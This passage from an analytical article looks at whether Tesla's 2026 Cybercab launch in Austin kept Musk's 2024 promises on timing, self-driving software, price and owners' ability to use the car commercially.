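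This time production began within the promised period, ten months before the deadline if the February car counts as the start. Jewiss (2026), in *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)*, judged that the car had joined the Austin taxi fleet on schedule. Orders opened seven weeks before the end of 2026. Tesla's record gave skeptics good reason for doubt, but several were too confident. In February, Electrek predicted in *Tesla fans think this reviewer will have to shave his hair* (2026) that readers would almost certainly never see Brownlee with a shaved head, which looks unlikely to hold as of December.

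Tesla's self-driving software is behind the schedule Musk gave in 2024, when he expected unsupervised driving on the Model 3 and Model Y in Texas and California during 2025. Tesla started its Austin taxi service that year with safety drivers aboard, and its cars in California still have drivers. Model Y owners must supervise their cars everywhere. Musk had also said that the ordinary models would drive themselves "well before" the Cybercab arrived, but Moravy told investors that the Cybercab would be the first fully autonomous vehicle Tesla delivers to customers.

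Tesla managed this partly by reducing what had to be ready. Software that can drive a two-seater around mapped parts of Austin is much easier to build than software that can drive any Model Y anywhere, and supporting a few hand-picked owners is easier than supporting thousands. Starting small is reasonable, but a company can keep a date more easily if it can reduce what it will deliver shortly before the deadline.

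### Whether it is the car Musk described

TechSpot calls the ban on commercial use "a clear break" from the 2024 pitch, and the ban is the strongest argument that Tesla is selling a different product. The income justified the car's oddities. A two-seater that can't leave town is a strange $30,000 purchase for a household, but it would be a good taxi. If the owner can't use it as one, it will sit parked for most of the day, which is the waste Musk said autonomy would end.

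Edwin Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, objected to the shepherd idea as soon as Musk announced it. He asked Tech Brew why Tesla would need individuals to buy ten cars at a time if the cars reliably made money, since investors would gladly pay for them. He also doubted that private owners would want to deal with a passenger who had been sick on the back seat. Olson is a competitor, but Tesla has since moved a long way toward his view, and plans to own most of the cars and do the cleaning. Hogan thinks this makes sense because a taxi service has to manage charging and maintenance and match cars to demand, which is easier with dedicated vehicles.

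Tesla may have had good reasons to change the plan, and the new one may well produce a better taxi service, but that doesn't help people who believed the old one. A buyer who only wants to be driven around Austin can get roughly what Musk described at the price he gave, plus a large monthly fee. Uber drivers who hoped to stop driving and run a small fleet of Cybercabs instead can only fill in Tesla's inquiry form for fleet buyers.
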